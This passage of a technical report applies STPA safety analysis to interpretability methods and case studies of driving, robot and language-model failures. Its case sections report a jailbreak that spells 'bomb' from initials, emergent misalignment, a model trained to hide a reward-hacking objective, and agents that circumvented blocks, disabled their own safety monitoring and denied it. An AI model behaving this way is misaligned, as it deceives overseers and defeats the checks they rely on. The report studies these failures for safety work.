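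The links are estimates, so the team still has to test them. Yavuz describes an example from Goodfire, which used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* in Qwen3-32B. Removing them changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba" and cut the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

Yavuz ran similar experiments on three smaller models, copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba". Changing the preferred answer to the *Lion King* riddle took as few as four, seven or eight of the 12 neurons, depending on the model. On other riddles, either of two sets with no neurons in common was often enough. An experiment like Goodfire's can therefore show that a group of neurons matters without showing that the whole group is needed or that no other group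 would work.

### The restored share

Patching can distinguish network A, which never represents the pedestrian in the dark, from network B, in which darkness cancels the pedestrian feature. The table also includes a network with both faults. This network uses network B's formula, but at dusk its pedestrian feature is 0 and its darkness feature is 1. The table shows the "brake" score for a failing image after the team copies in features from a normal image. The car stops at a score of 3.0 but not at 1.1.

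| Copied from the normal image | Network A | Network B | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian feature | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Darkness feature | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Both features | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The last column shows why the team should also copy states together. Copying either state alone has no effect, so a team that copied them only one at a time would wrongly rule out both features as causes.

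The result is rarely all or nothing in a real network, so researchers divide the change in the output by the original difference:

restored share = (patched margin − failing margin) ÷ (normal margin − failing margin)

Suppose the margin for one matched pair is +2.0 on the normal image and −1.0 on the failing one. Copying in the pedestrian state raises the failing margin to +1.4. The restored share is (1.4 + 1.0) ÷ (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.8, and the car brakes. An unrelated change of equal size restores only 0.03, so disturbing the layer is not enough by itself. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

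This is good evidence that the car would have braked on that image if the pedestrian state had been as strong as in the normal image. But the copied activations may record brightness as well as the pedestrian. The team can check this by copying the same activations from a well-lit image of the empty road. If that also restores most of the margin, the label "pedestrian state" is wrong. The test also doesn't explain why the state was weak. To find out, the team would need to examine the earlier layers.

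The missing 0.2 doesn't have to come from one other fault, because shares from separate copies don't have to add up to 1. If 0.8 is an average over many pairs, eight pairs in ten may have recovered fully and two not at all. Those two might have a different cause and need a different repair, so the team should report the result for each pair.

### Sufficient for braking, necessary for braking

Copying the strong state from a normal image into the network's run on a failing image tests whether that state is sufficient for braking there. Copying the weak state from a failing image into the run on a normal image tests whether the strong state is necessary for braking in good light. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls these directions denoising and noising. "Necessary" and "sufficient" swap when the question is about the accident. If restoring the strong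 state makes the car brake, the weak state was necessary for the failure on that image.

Suppose copying the weak dusk state into the normal image lowers its margin from +2.0 to +0.8. The car still brakes, perhaps because the pedestrian's outline triggers other features in good light. The weak state was necessary for the failure at dusk, but it isn't enough to cause a failure by itself. A scenario that listed the weak state as the only cause would omit whatever else the darkness changed.

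The two tests also give different sizes of effect, 2.4 for restoring the state and 1.2 for removing it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the gap is an interaction between the state and the rest of the network:

interaction = normal − restored − damaged + failing

Here, "restored" and "damaged" are the margins after the two copies. The interaction is 2.0 − 1.4 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −1.2, which equals the difference between the effects. A negative interaction means that the state matters less when the rest of the network is processing a normal input.

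Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much this changes the conclusions of real studies. They ranked attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, using each kind of test. The rankings agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996) when the paired sentences differed by a single word, but the correlation fell as low as 0.10 with less similar pairs. This is a reason to use closely matched images, though a test can miss important parts of the network if the pairs are too similar. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, some heads that detect a repeated name ranked much lower when the paired sentence also repeated a name.

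The measured effect of one part of the network might change when engineers alter an earlier part. They can test this by altering the earlier part and measuring the later part's effect again. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ran this test on a well-studied connection between attention heads in GPT-2 small in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat the result as exploratory, but it is encouraging for this connection.

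### When other parts seem to compensate

Ablation can also make an important state look unimportant, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increased and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between inputs and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

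A network's apparent compensation for a deleted signal may not be a reaction to the damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and weakened the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. Of 81 later directions in the activations that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to it. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which already oppose the signal in the undamaged model and oppose it less as it weakens.

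In the braking network, the pedestrian state might add 3 to the margin while a counterweight subtracts 1 whenever that state is strong. Removing the state also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 3. The counterweight works against braking whenever the network recognises a pedestrian, but an analyst who saw the smaller drop might think a backup had switched on, and might even rely on it as a safeguard.

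Ahmad and colleagues tested one main task, and their account doesn't cover every apparent backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had identified as backups. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working, so they weren't compensating. Another head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were removed. If the car still brakes after the team removes a state, the team can't conclude that the state is irrelevant until it has also removed the likely backups.

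### What extracted features leave out

An analyst who tests features extracted by a sparse autoencoder can only find causes that the autoencoder captured, and sparse autoencoders don't reproduce a layer's activations exactly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

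The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from Mueller and colleagues, compared ways of finding a known variable inside language models. One variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question. The researchers swapped the supposed variable between two questions and counted how often the model's answer changed as predicted. The results for the model Gemma 2, averaged over its layers, were:

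| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search, which learns directions for the chosen variable | 76% |
| Single neurons, selected for the variable | 63% |
| Sparse autoencoder features, selected for the variable | 54% |

The learned directions did best here, which again favours searching for the pedestrian state directly in the dusk scenario and using extracted features only to suggest rival explanations. But the learned directions are not reliable on every task. For the digit carried in two-digit addition, the method averaged 31% in Gemma 2 and 54% in Llama 3.1.

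Transcoders have a similar gap because they imitate a layer imperfectly. Attribution graphs usually put what the transcoder misses into error terms, which affect the output but have no readable meaning. If most of the dusk margin passes through these terms, the graph hasn't explained the failure. The team can check an autoencoder or transcoder by running the failing image with the reconstructed activations in place of the originals. If the car now brakes, the reconstruction has lost something that contributed to the failure.

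### Unnatural activations

Copying a state from one image into another may create a combination of activations that never occurs in use, even though the state is natural in its original image. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the point defined by two activations always stays within a circle of radius 1, and two images produce the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first activation from the first image and the second from the second image gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from its centre. They found that several common techniques push activations out of their natural range. Sometimes this is harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but it can also trigger calculations that the network never performs on real inputs.

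The car could then brake in the experiment for a reason unrelated to how it normally brakes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and tried to detect when an intervention succeeded through those pathways. Measuring how unusual the changed activations looked was a poor way to detect this. In every model, two common distance measures did worse than chance on one of the two tasks.

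A test of units further along the network worked better. To apply it to the braking network, the team would record the range of values each later unit takes across ordinary images that make the car brake. They would then repeat the patch while holding every later unit within its recorded range. If the car no longer brakes, the original result depended on abnormal activity. The test detected Liu and Chen's pathways well when individual units left their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

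In unmodified models, successful interventions usually depended on units outside their normal range only in rare cases. The share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was about 30% for one task, but only when the search for effective directions excluded those the model was known to use. The risk is therefore greatest when a team searches hard for an intervention that works, including by steering with larger and larger values of α.

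### Effects that vanish on new inputs

A state that restores braking on one street may have no effect on another. Yavuz found that groups of neurons selected for one riddle still worked on rewordings of it but had much weaker effects on other riddles. The held-out pairs should therefore include different streets, clothing and distances, not only more frames from the same drive. If the effect appears in some pairs but not others, the team may have found one of several causes and should narrow the scenario to the conditions where the effect holds.

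Success on new inputs isn't proof either, because a flexible enough search can match almost any algorithm to a network. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network that performs the task if the matching can be as complicated as needed. In their experiments, complicated matchings reached 100% accuracy on held-out inputs even for untrained language models with random weights. Yet *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) later reported that non-linear methods substantially improved scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Simpler methods can also mislead, since *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear matchings can combine unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for.

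A useful control is to run the whole search again on a braking network with random weights. If the search finds an equally convincing "pedestrian state" there, the original finding was an artifact of the search.

### A location that depends on the method

Two competent analysts can also find different causes in the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every subset of its units and connections, and they found 85 subsets, called circuits, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit could be interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. A network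 that must also respond to cyclists and deer may therefore allow fewer explanations than one trained for a single job, though nobody can check every circuit in a network that large.

Findings from 2026 conflict on how much this matters in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different but worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Here the differences came mostly from the extraction and didn't reveal separate mechanisms.

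*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) kept the model and task fixed and varied the method, using only settings from published tools, to test whether a company could rely on such evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Two analysts who each chose at random from the 7,561 combinations of settings that produced a result would reach different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, the analysts would disagree about the layers 27% of the time. The circuits also behaved differently, so they weren't just different descriptions of the same mechanism. Mahale tested only GPT-2 small on one task, and nearly all of these reliability studies used language models, so the figures for a camera network could be better or worse.

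The team should choose its method and measure before looking at the dusk images, then repeat the analysis with at least one other reasonable choice. If the weak pedestrian state appears in layer 9 under one method and layer 12 under another, the team can keep the loss scenario as long as restoring the state works in both places, because the scenario describes a state, not a layer. But if one method's results suggest a weak pedestrian state and the other's suggest darkness cancelling a strong one, the team doesn't yet know which requirement to write, because the two causes need different repairs.

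## What investigators have traced inside real networks

Researchers have looked for the internal causes of unwanted behaviour in language models, robot arms and driving networks, but none of them used STPA. The STPA categories given for the findings below are this report's interpretation, and some findings fit two categories or none.

### A familiar name and an invented answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. They asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The unsafe control action is giving a title when the model doesn't know one.

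The team built attribution graphs from transcoders with 30 million features. They began by asking the model an easier question, which sport a named person plays. For Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know, a group of "can't answer" features led it to apologize. These features seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball". The team then changed the features and checked how the model answered.

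| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | The model sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | The model invents an answer |
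| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" | The model eventually refuses |

In the Karpathy case, several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Recognising the name was apparently enough for the model to respond as if it had stored the answer.

Faulty interpretation is the STPA category that fits best, because the name really is familiar but the model draws the wrong conclusion from that. The fit is imperfect because a process model normally describes the controlled process and its surroundings, and this conclusion is about the controller's own knowledge. An analyst could also call the cause a bad decision rule, "answer if the name is familiar". Both descriptions lead to the requirement that recognising a person must not be enough to switch off the refusal.

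The trace is incomplete. Strengthening "unknown name" should have made the model refuse the Jordan question, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. The cases they published are successes, and they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

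In later work, Anthropic found other influences on the same refusal. Having the model role-play as a child strengthened its "I don't know" features even when it could otherwise answer the question, and a feature for hard-to-solve problems also affected them. A requirement about names would not cover these cases.

### A request recognised too late

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a trick that partly defeats the model's refusals. The user gave a phrase whose initials spell "bomb", asked how to make one and told the model to answer immediately. The model spelled out the word, wrote a sentence of general information and then refused to continue. It refuses the same question immediately when asked plainly.

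The attribution graph suggests that separate groups of features each contributed a letter to the output, and that the model never combined the letters into an internal representation of the word. The features for dangerous requests responded only after the model had written the word and could read it back. Without the graph, an observer might conclude instead that the model decoded the word and disregarded the danger.

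In Thomas's terms, the process model updated too late, which is possible because a language model receives its own earlier words as input. There was a second delay because the model refused only at the start of a new sentence. When the team switched off the features for new sentences and held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying, so the cause of the second delay is less certain than the cause of the first.

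The two delays call for different requirements. The model must decode a disguised request before it starts to answer, and it must be able to refuse in the middle of a sentence. More training on plainly worded dangerous requests might not meet either requirement.

### A persona that training strengthened

Early in 2025, researchers found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model, trained on bad advice only about cars, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

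To find the cause, the OpenAI team compared the model before and after this training:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and recorded 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features at the middle layer.
2. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen the most.
3. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious answers.
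4. They read the texts that activated those ten.

The strongest feature responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed such answers. The rise in its activation was enough to distinguish every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

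Among STPA's categories, the toxic persona feature is closest to a mode. It stays active over long stretches of text and changes how the model answers many kinds of question, much as a fault mode changes how a computer uses its sensors. A wrong belief is less likely, since steering with the feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. The main alternative is the model's responsibilities, because a character with harmful aims may have displaced the assistant's goals. The experiments can't distinguish this from a mode. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the retrained models.

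The insecure-code model was easy to repair. Training it on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each left 0.1% of its answers misaligned, which was one ambiguous reply. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. But the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on correct code, so the main effect of training in another subject was to stop the fault from spreading. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps.

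An analyst who knew only that the training data was bad would have proposed the same repair, good data, without needing the persona feature. Looking inside the model was more useful for early warning. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, while the behavioural test still showed 0% misalignment. Malicious answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

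Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it at will and had a copy of the model from before a brief retraining. A team whose braking network began to miss pedestrians after an update would be in a similar position, and could run both versions on the same dusk images. If the network had always missed them, the team would have no good version for comparison.

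### Auditing with and without access

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether access to a model's weights and training data helps investigators find what is wrong with it. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the programs that score answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. In STPA's terms, the successful teams found a fault in the model's responsibilities.

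This is the closest thing to a fair comparison between an open and a closed network, but it doesn't isolate the value of reading activations, because the successful teams could also search the training data. That search may reveal an objective without any work on the network itself. The sample is also small, with only four teams and one model.

Two models can also behave alike but differ inside, as the hypothetical networks A and B do. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) produced such pairs from three sizes of Qwen1.5, an open language model. One model in each pair received only safety training. The other learned from 1,000 harmful examples before receiving the same safety training. Both then refused nearly all of 320 harmful requests. But when the team trained both on the same new harmful examples, the model with earlier harmful training started complying sooner, on average,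 at every size.

Before that last step, the team had looked inside the models with a lens, a tool that translates a layer's activations into a ranked list of words. They took the top 20 words at four points in each answer, and a separate language model judged how many named a harmful goal or method relevant to the request. The previously exposed models averaged slightly more such words. The largest average gap, in the middle-sized model, was 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every ten lists.

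The difference is small and depends on the tool. In one comparison on the smallest model, the gap was 0.111 with the team's lens and −0.006 with a simpler one. The models were also writing their own refusals at the time, so part of the gap could come from different wording. Yang and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so it is unclear whether the extra words contributed to the later weakness. The early harmful training could have caused both.

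No STPA category fits this result, because neither model was doing anything unsafe when the team read its activations. The result is more relevant to how developers control later updates, since two models that pass the same tests may need different precautions before retraining. A developer could also learn which precautions a model needs without reading its activations, by retraining a copy and testing it, but that takes longer and requires guessing what the next training data will contain.

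### Robots that close the gripper too soon

Most STPA cases involve machines that move, and the most relevant study of a network's internals is about robot arms. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, developed a method called MIND for networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the network estimated the bowl's position wrongly or commanded the gripper to close too early. An STPA analyst would put the first error under the process model and the second under the control algorithm.

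MIND extracts features with a sparse autoencoder and names them from a fixed list. Some names describe the situation, such as "gripper near the bowl", and others describe the upcoming command, such as "gripper closing next". MIND keeps a name only if it is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires in attempts not used to choose the name. In the worked example, the "gripper closing next" feature fired while the "gripper near the bowl" feature did not, which MIND reports as an early decision to close.

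The team checked the decision features by holding them at a high value while the simulated robot moved. In a network called OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In another network, π0.5, the effect was reversed. Strengthening a feature named for movement in one direction cut movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. An engineer who assumed that a stronger feature meant more of the named movement would have made the wrong correction.

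They didn't run this check on the features for situations, so there is no evidence that the gripper's closing depends on the feature for being near the bowl. The naming rule also makes false beliefs harder to find. A false belief would look like that feature firing when the gripper was nowhere near the bowl, but a feature that often did this would fail the 90% test. A feature's silence is ambiguous too, because a feature can be reliable when it fires and still miss many cases. MIND is therefore better suited to finding bad decisions than wrong beliefs.

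MIND detects failures well, at least in simulation. With π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor that used the full activations. It had much more difficulty identifying the kind of failure. Its written diagnosis was right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a mechanical rule applied to the same record. On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, it was right for 3 of the 8 failures the team could score. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover every phase of a task.

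The real robot also had to stack two cups inside a third. MIND's best monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but missed every attempt that failed on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

### Driving networks

Work on driving networks seldom starts from a failure. Gagvani and colleagues, for example, wanted to know which features their planner had. They edited images to change one thing at a time, such as a traffic light's state or the presence of a stop sign, and found features that responded. Adjusting single features predictably changed the planned path's curvature and braking.

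One of their measurements suggests a loss scenario. They fed the planner many combinations of image, route instruction and past motion, and measured how much each input contributed to the variation in its final features. The image accounted for 14.3% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds or so came from the route instruction and past motion alone. That share would change with the combinations tested, and it doesn't show that the planner drives badly. But Thomas asks analysts to consider whether another input could override a correct signal, so a team might check whether the planner still brakes for a pedestrian when its route and recent speed both favour driving on.

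Motzkus and Bernhard found a feature in the driving model GTRS that negatively affected several of the scores the model uses to choose a path. To repair the model, they set this feature and two closely correlated ones to zero.

| Measure (1 is best) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
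| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The autoencoder itself lowers the score slightly. The original model scored 0.524, so the true gain is about 0.07. The car became more cautious, choosing slower paths that stayed in its lane over fast, risky ones.

Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what any of the three features represents. The features might represent a false belief that the road ahead is clear, or a preference for speed over safety. In STPA, the first would belong to the process model and the second to the control algorithm. Removing the features repairs the behavior without identifying its cause, and an engineer can't tell from the result when a cautious car would be the wrong choice. Motzkus and Bernhard also compare the removal only with leaving the features unchanged, not with removing three others, so they don't show how much the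 effect depends on these three in particular.

The link found between the "car ahead" features and the traffic-light score implies that the system could fail in a new way when it is behind a car that runs a red light. The benchmark is poorly suited to checking this, because the traffic-light score was already almost perfect.

There is little evidence on control networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds only a few studies that look inside robot models of the kind Ahmed and colleagues tested. For driving, Jeon and colleagues' work on weak signals before simulated collisions comes closest to an accident investigation. None of these studies traces a missed pedestrian on a real road to an internal state in the network.

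### Incidents in real use

AI companies have begun to examine their models' internals after incidents. Anthropic reported doing so in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's abilities and risks. In a few episodes, early versions of the model went beyond what users had allowed. In one, the model acknowledged that a block on its actions was appropriate and then tried to get around it. Internal features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes, even when the model's written reasoning did not make clear whether it was aware of what it was doing.

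If the model did represent these actions as forbidden, its process model was correct on that point. The fault would lie in its control algorithm or its responsibilities, and clearer warnings would help little. But an active feature didn't necessarily cause the behaviour, as the left-turn markings in GTRS showed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the card, describes steering experiments that give stronger evidence of cause. According to the summary, steering toward calm, positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased destructive behaviour, while steering toward frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects. The emotional state would then be a kind of mode, but few engineers would want a safety requirement that keeps an agent frustrated.

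Anthropic also investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found two recurring problems: the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The first is a clear case of faulty interpretation, and the second belongs under the control algorithm or responsibilities. Neither description identifies a feature or a layer, but they would still be enough for many requirements, because a barrier that keeps the model off the real internet works in both cases.

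In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

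An analyst can use this account to write the outside scenario, in which the agent receives an instruction that doesn't authorise the change and makes the change anyway. At least two internal explanations fit. The agent may have misunderstood the instruction's scope, or it may have understood it and given more weight to finishing the task. The false denial may have a separate cause. OpenAI is working to make it harder for its models to disable monitoring, which would help under either explanation.

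### How far each trace reached

The table compares the cases. "Tested" means that the investigators changed the internal state and observed the effect on behaviour.

| Case | STPA category | Unit | Tested | New failures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented papers (Lindsey and colleagues) | Faulty interpretation | Groups of features and the links between them | Yes | Implied, but not measured |
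| Late refusal (Lindsey and colleagues) | Process model updated too late | Groups of features | In part, with mixed results | No |
| Malicious answers (Wang and colleagues) | Mode, or responsibilities | Single features | Yes, in both directions | Yes, before the main test showed them |
| Matched refusals (Yang and colleagues) | None | Words read from whole layers | No | A difference in later susceptibility, cause unknown |
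| Early gripper closure (Ahmed and colleagues) | Control algorithm | Single features | Decisions only | Failures detected, type usually wrong |
| Risky paths (Motzkus and Bernhard) | Not classifiable | Three features | Yes | No |
| Weakened monitoring (ABC News) | Open | None | No | No |

The team studying the invented papers came closest to tracing a full circuit, because it traced how one group of features suppresses another. No case relies on a single neuron. Two of the three clearest classifications come from language models, where an investigator can read the text that activates a feature and often guess its meaning. This is much harder in the case of the risky paths, where a feature responds to a whole street scene.

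None of the cases matches network A, where restoring a missing belief corrects the behaviour. A faulty decision is easier to confirm than a missing belief, because an investigator can force a command and watch the machine move. To confirm a missing belief, the investigator has to know how that network would represent the correct belief and then insert it.

MIND detects attempts that are going wrong in ways it has seen before. A causal explanation should also let investigators predict where the next failure will occur, as network B's does for the unlit tunnel. The explanation for invented papers is specific enough to test in a similar way. A team could collect the names of several hundred researchers, measure how strongly each name activates the "known" features, and ask the model for a paper by each person. If the explanation is right, the model should invent titles most often when it is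 familiar with the name but doesn't know the person's papers, and mostly refuse when the researcher is obscure.

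## Turning an internal cause into a requirement, and knowing when to stop

Suppose the braking network turns out to be network A. Restoring the pedestrian state makes the car brake in most of the held-out dusk images, so the weak state was a cause of the missed pedestrians. STPA's tradition gives a reason to look further before repairing that state.

### The objection to root causes

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, wanted accident models that go beyond blame and help engineers learn about every factor, including social and organisational ones. Thomas (2015), in *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, uses a slide of hers on what happens when people instead assume that an accident has a root cause. They usually settle on an operator's error or a failed component, fix that symptom but not the process that produced it, and have the same accident again.

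Thomas's example is a DC-10 airliner that lost a cargo door in flight in 1972. Part of the floor collapsed and cut the control cables and hydraulics that ran along it. The pilot had taught himself to fly with only the engines, and everybody survived. Thomas asks what an investigator who blamed the baggage handler would change. Better training would have left the door and the floor as they were. In 1974 another DC-10 lost a cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

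It is as tempting to stop the analysis at a weak pedestrian state as at the baggage handler. Qi and colleagues say that DeepSTPA models a network's layers to detect "root causes", and that going deeper leads to more effective repairs. Kou and colleagues make a similar claim for UniSTPA, though they describe tracing hazards to "deeper issues" in the data, architecture and training objective.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Leveson objects to the idea of a single cause that explains the accident and whose removal prevents it. Qi and colleagues mostly mean a cause that lies further back than the observed failure, and they expect to find several, in the architecture, the training or the data collection. Leveson's objection does not apply to this second meaning, as long as the analyst keeps looking for other causes and can name someone able to change each one. The second meaning gives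 no special status to causes inside the network. "Deeper" in DeepSTPA can mean further into the layers or further back into development, but only tracing causes back into development leads to people who can change them.

Thomas makes the same point about ordinary software. A pipe can rust without anybody making a decision, but to understand why software is wrong, an investigator has to learn about the people and processes that created it. Engineers based the tests for the Mars lander's software on its existing requirements, so testing didn't reveal the missing one. A team that takes its test images from the same collection drives as its training images has the same problem.

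### From the weak state to the missing feedback

For the braking network, suppose that the training set has 200,000 images, of which only 600 show a pedestrian at dusk. The collection plan asked for "day" and "night", so the camera cars drove from nine to four and again from ten to midnight. Owners later complained 14 times about late braking at dusk. The complaints went to dealers, who checked the brakes, found nothing wrong and closed the cases. (All of these details are illustrative.)

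| Level | What it explains | Who can act | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pedestrian state | Why the car didn't brake for these pedestrians | The network's engineers | A minimum braking rate for faint pedestrians |
| Few dusk images | Why the state is weak when contrast is low | The training team | A minimum number of images for each range of contrast |
| A plan that listed only day and night | Why there were few dusk images | Whoever approves the plan | Coverage of every light level in which the car may drive |
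| No route from dealers to the data team | Why nobody corrected the plan | The company's safety managers | Complaints about braking reach the data team within a week, with the recorded images |

The requirements in the lower rows prevent more kinds of accident. For example, a working route from dealers to the data team would also bring in reports of cyclists missed in fog, which repairing the pedestrian state would not do. But if a company fixed only the reporting, its cars already on the road would still miss pedestrians, so it needs requirements at more than one level.

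STPA's categories are easier to apply to the bottom rows of the table than to the network's internal state. The data team is a controller whose commands are decisions about what to collect. Its process model includes the belief that the training set covers the roads where the car drives. That belief is wrong because nobody designed the feedback that would have corrected it, and missing feedback is one of the Handbook's standard causes. An analyst can confirm this by talking to people and reading the plan, without probing the network. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the STAMP method for accidents that have already happened. *Investigation of the Use of CAST* (2021), a project on its possible uses in US nuclear regulation, makes the related claim that CAST identifies systemic factors that root cause analysis often overlooks.

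The feedback was still missing when the car drove on, so the table doesn't show a chain of events, though it looks like one. Barrett and colleagues note that STPA's developers now suggest working from the hazard to its causes, partly because a cause and a hazard can occur at the same time.

The table also leaves out some branches. The people who labelled the images may have overlooked pedestrians in the dark ones, and the network would then have learned not to brake for a faint outline. In that case, collecting more dusk images and labelling them the same way would make the network worse. The team therefore needs evidence for each link in the table. The link between the internal state and the training images is the hardest to establish.

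### Linking a state to training images

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training image contributed to a given behavior of the trained network. The direct method is to remove an image, retrain the network and compare its behavior with the original's. This takes one training run for each image tested, and two runs that start from different random weights may differ by more than the effect of removing one image.

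A cheaper estimate follows from how training works. Each step changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where L(z) is the error on training image z, ∇ means the list of slopes with respect to the weights, and η is the size of the step. If s is the strength of the pedestrian state for the dusk image, the step changes it by approximately:

change in s ≈ −η ∇s · ∇L(z)

With two weights, a step size of 0.1, ∇s = (0.5, 0.2) and ∇L(z) = (0.4, −0.1), the change is −0.1 × (0.20 − 0.02) = −0.018, so this image slightly weakened the pedestrian state. The team adds up these changes for each image over all the steps that used it, then ranks the images. People usually apply the method to an output instead of an internal state, but the calculation is the same.

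This scoring method fails on Network A's pedestrian state, which is 0 at dusk because the function f replaced a negative sum with zero. A small change in the weights leaves the state at zero, so ∇s is zero and every training image gets a score of zero. The team has to score the images using the sum before f is applied.

Attribution has a more basic limitation in the dusk case. It ranks only images in the training set, and the suspected cause is a lack of dusk images. The ranking might show that shadows in daylight scenes pushed the state down, but it can't score the missing images.

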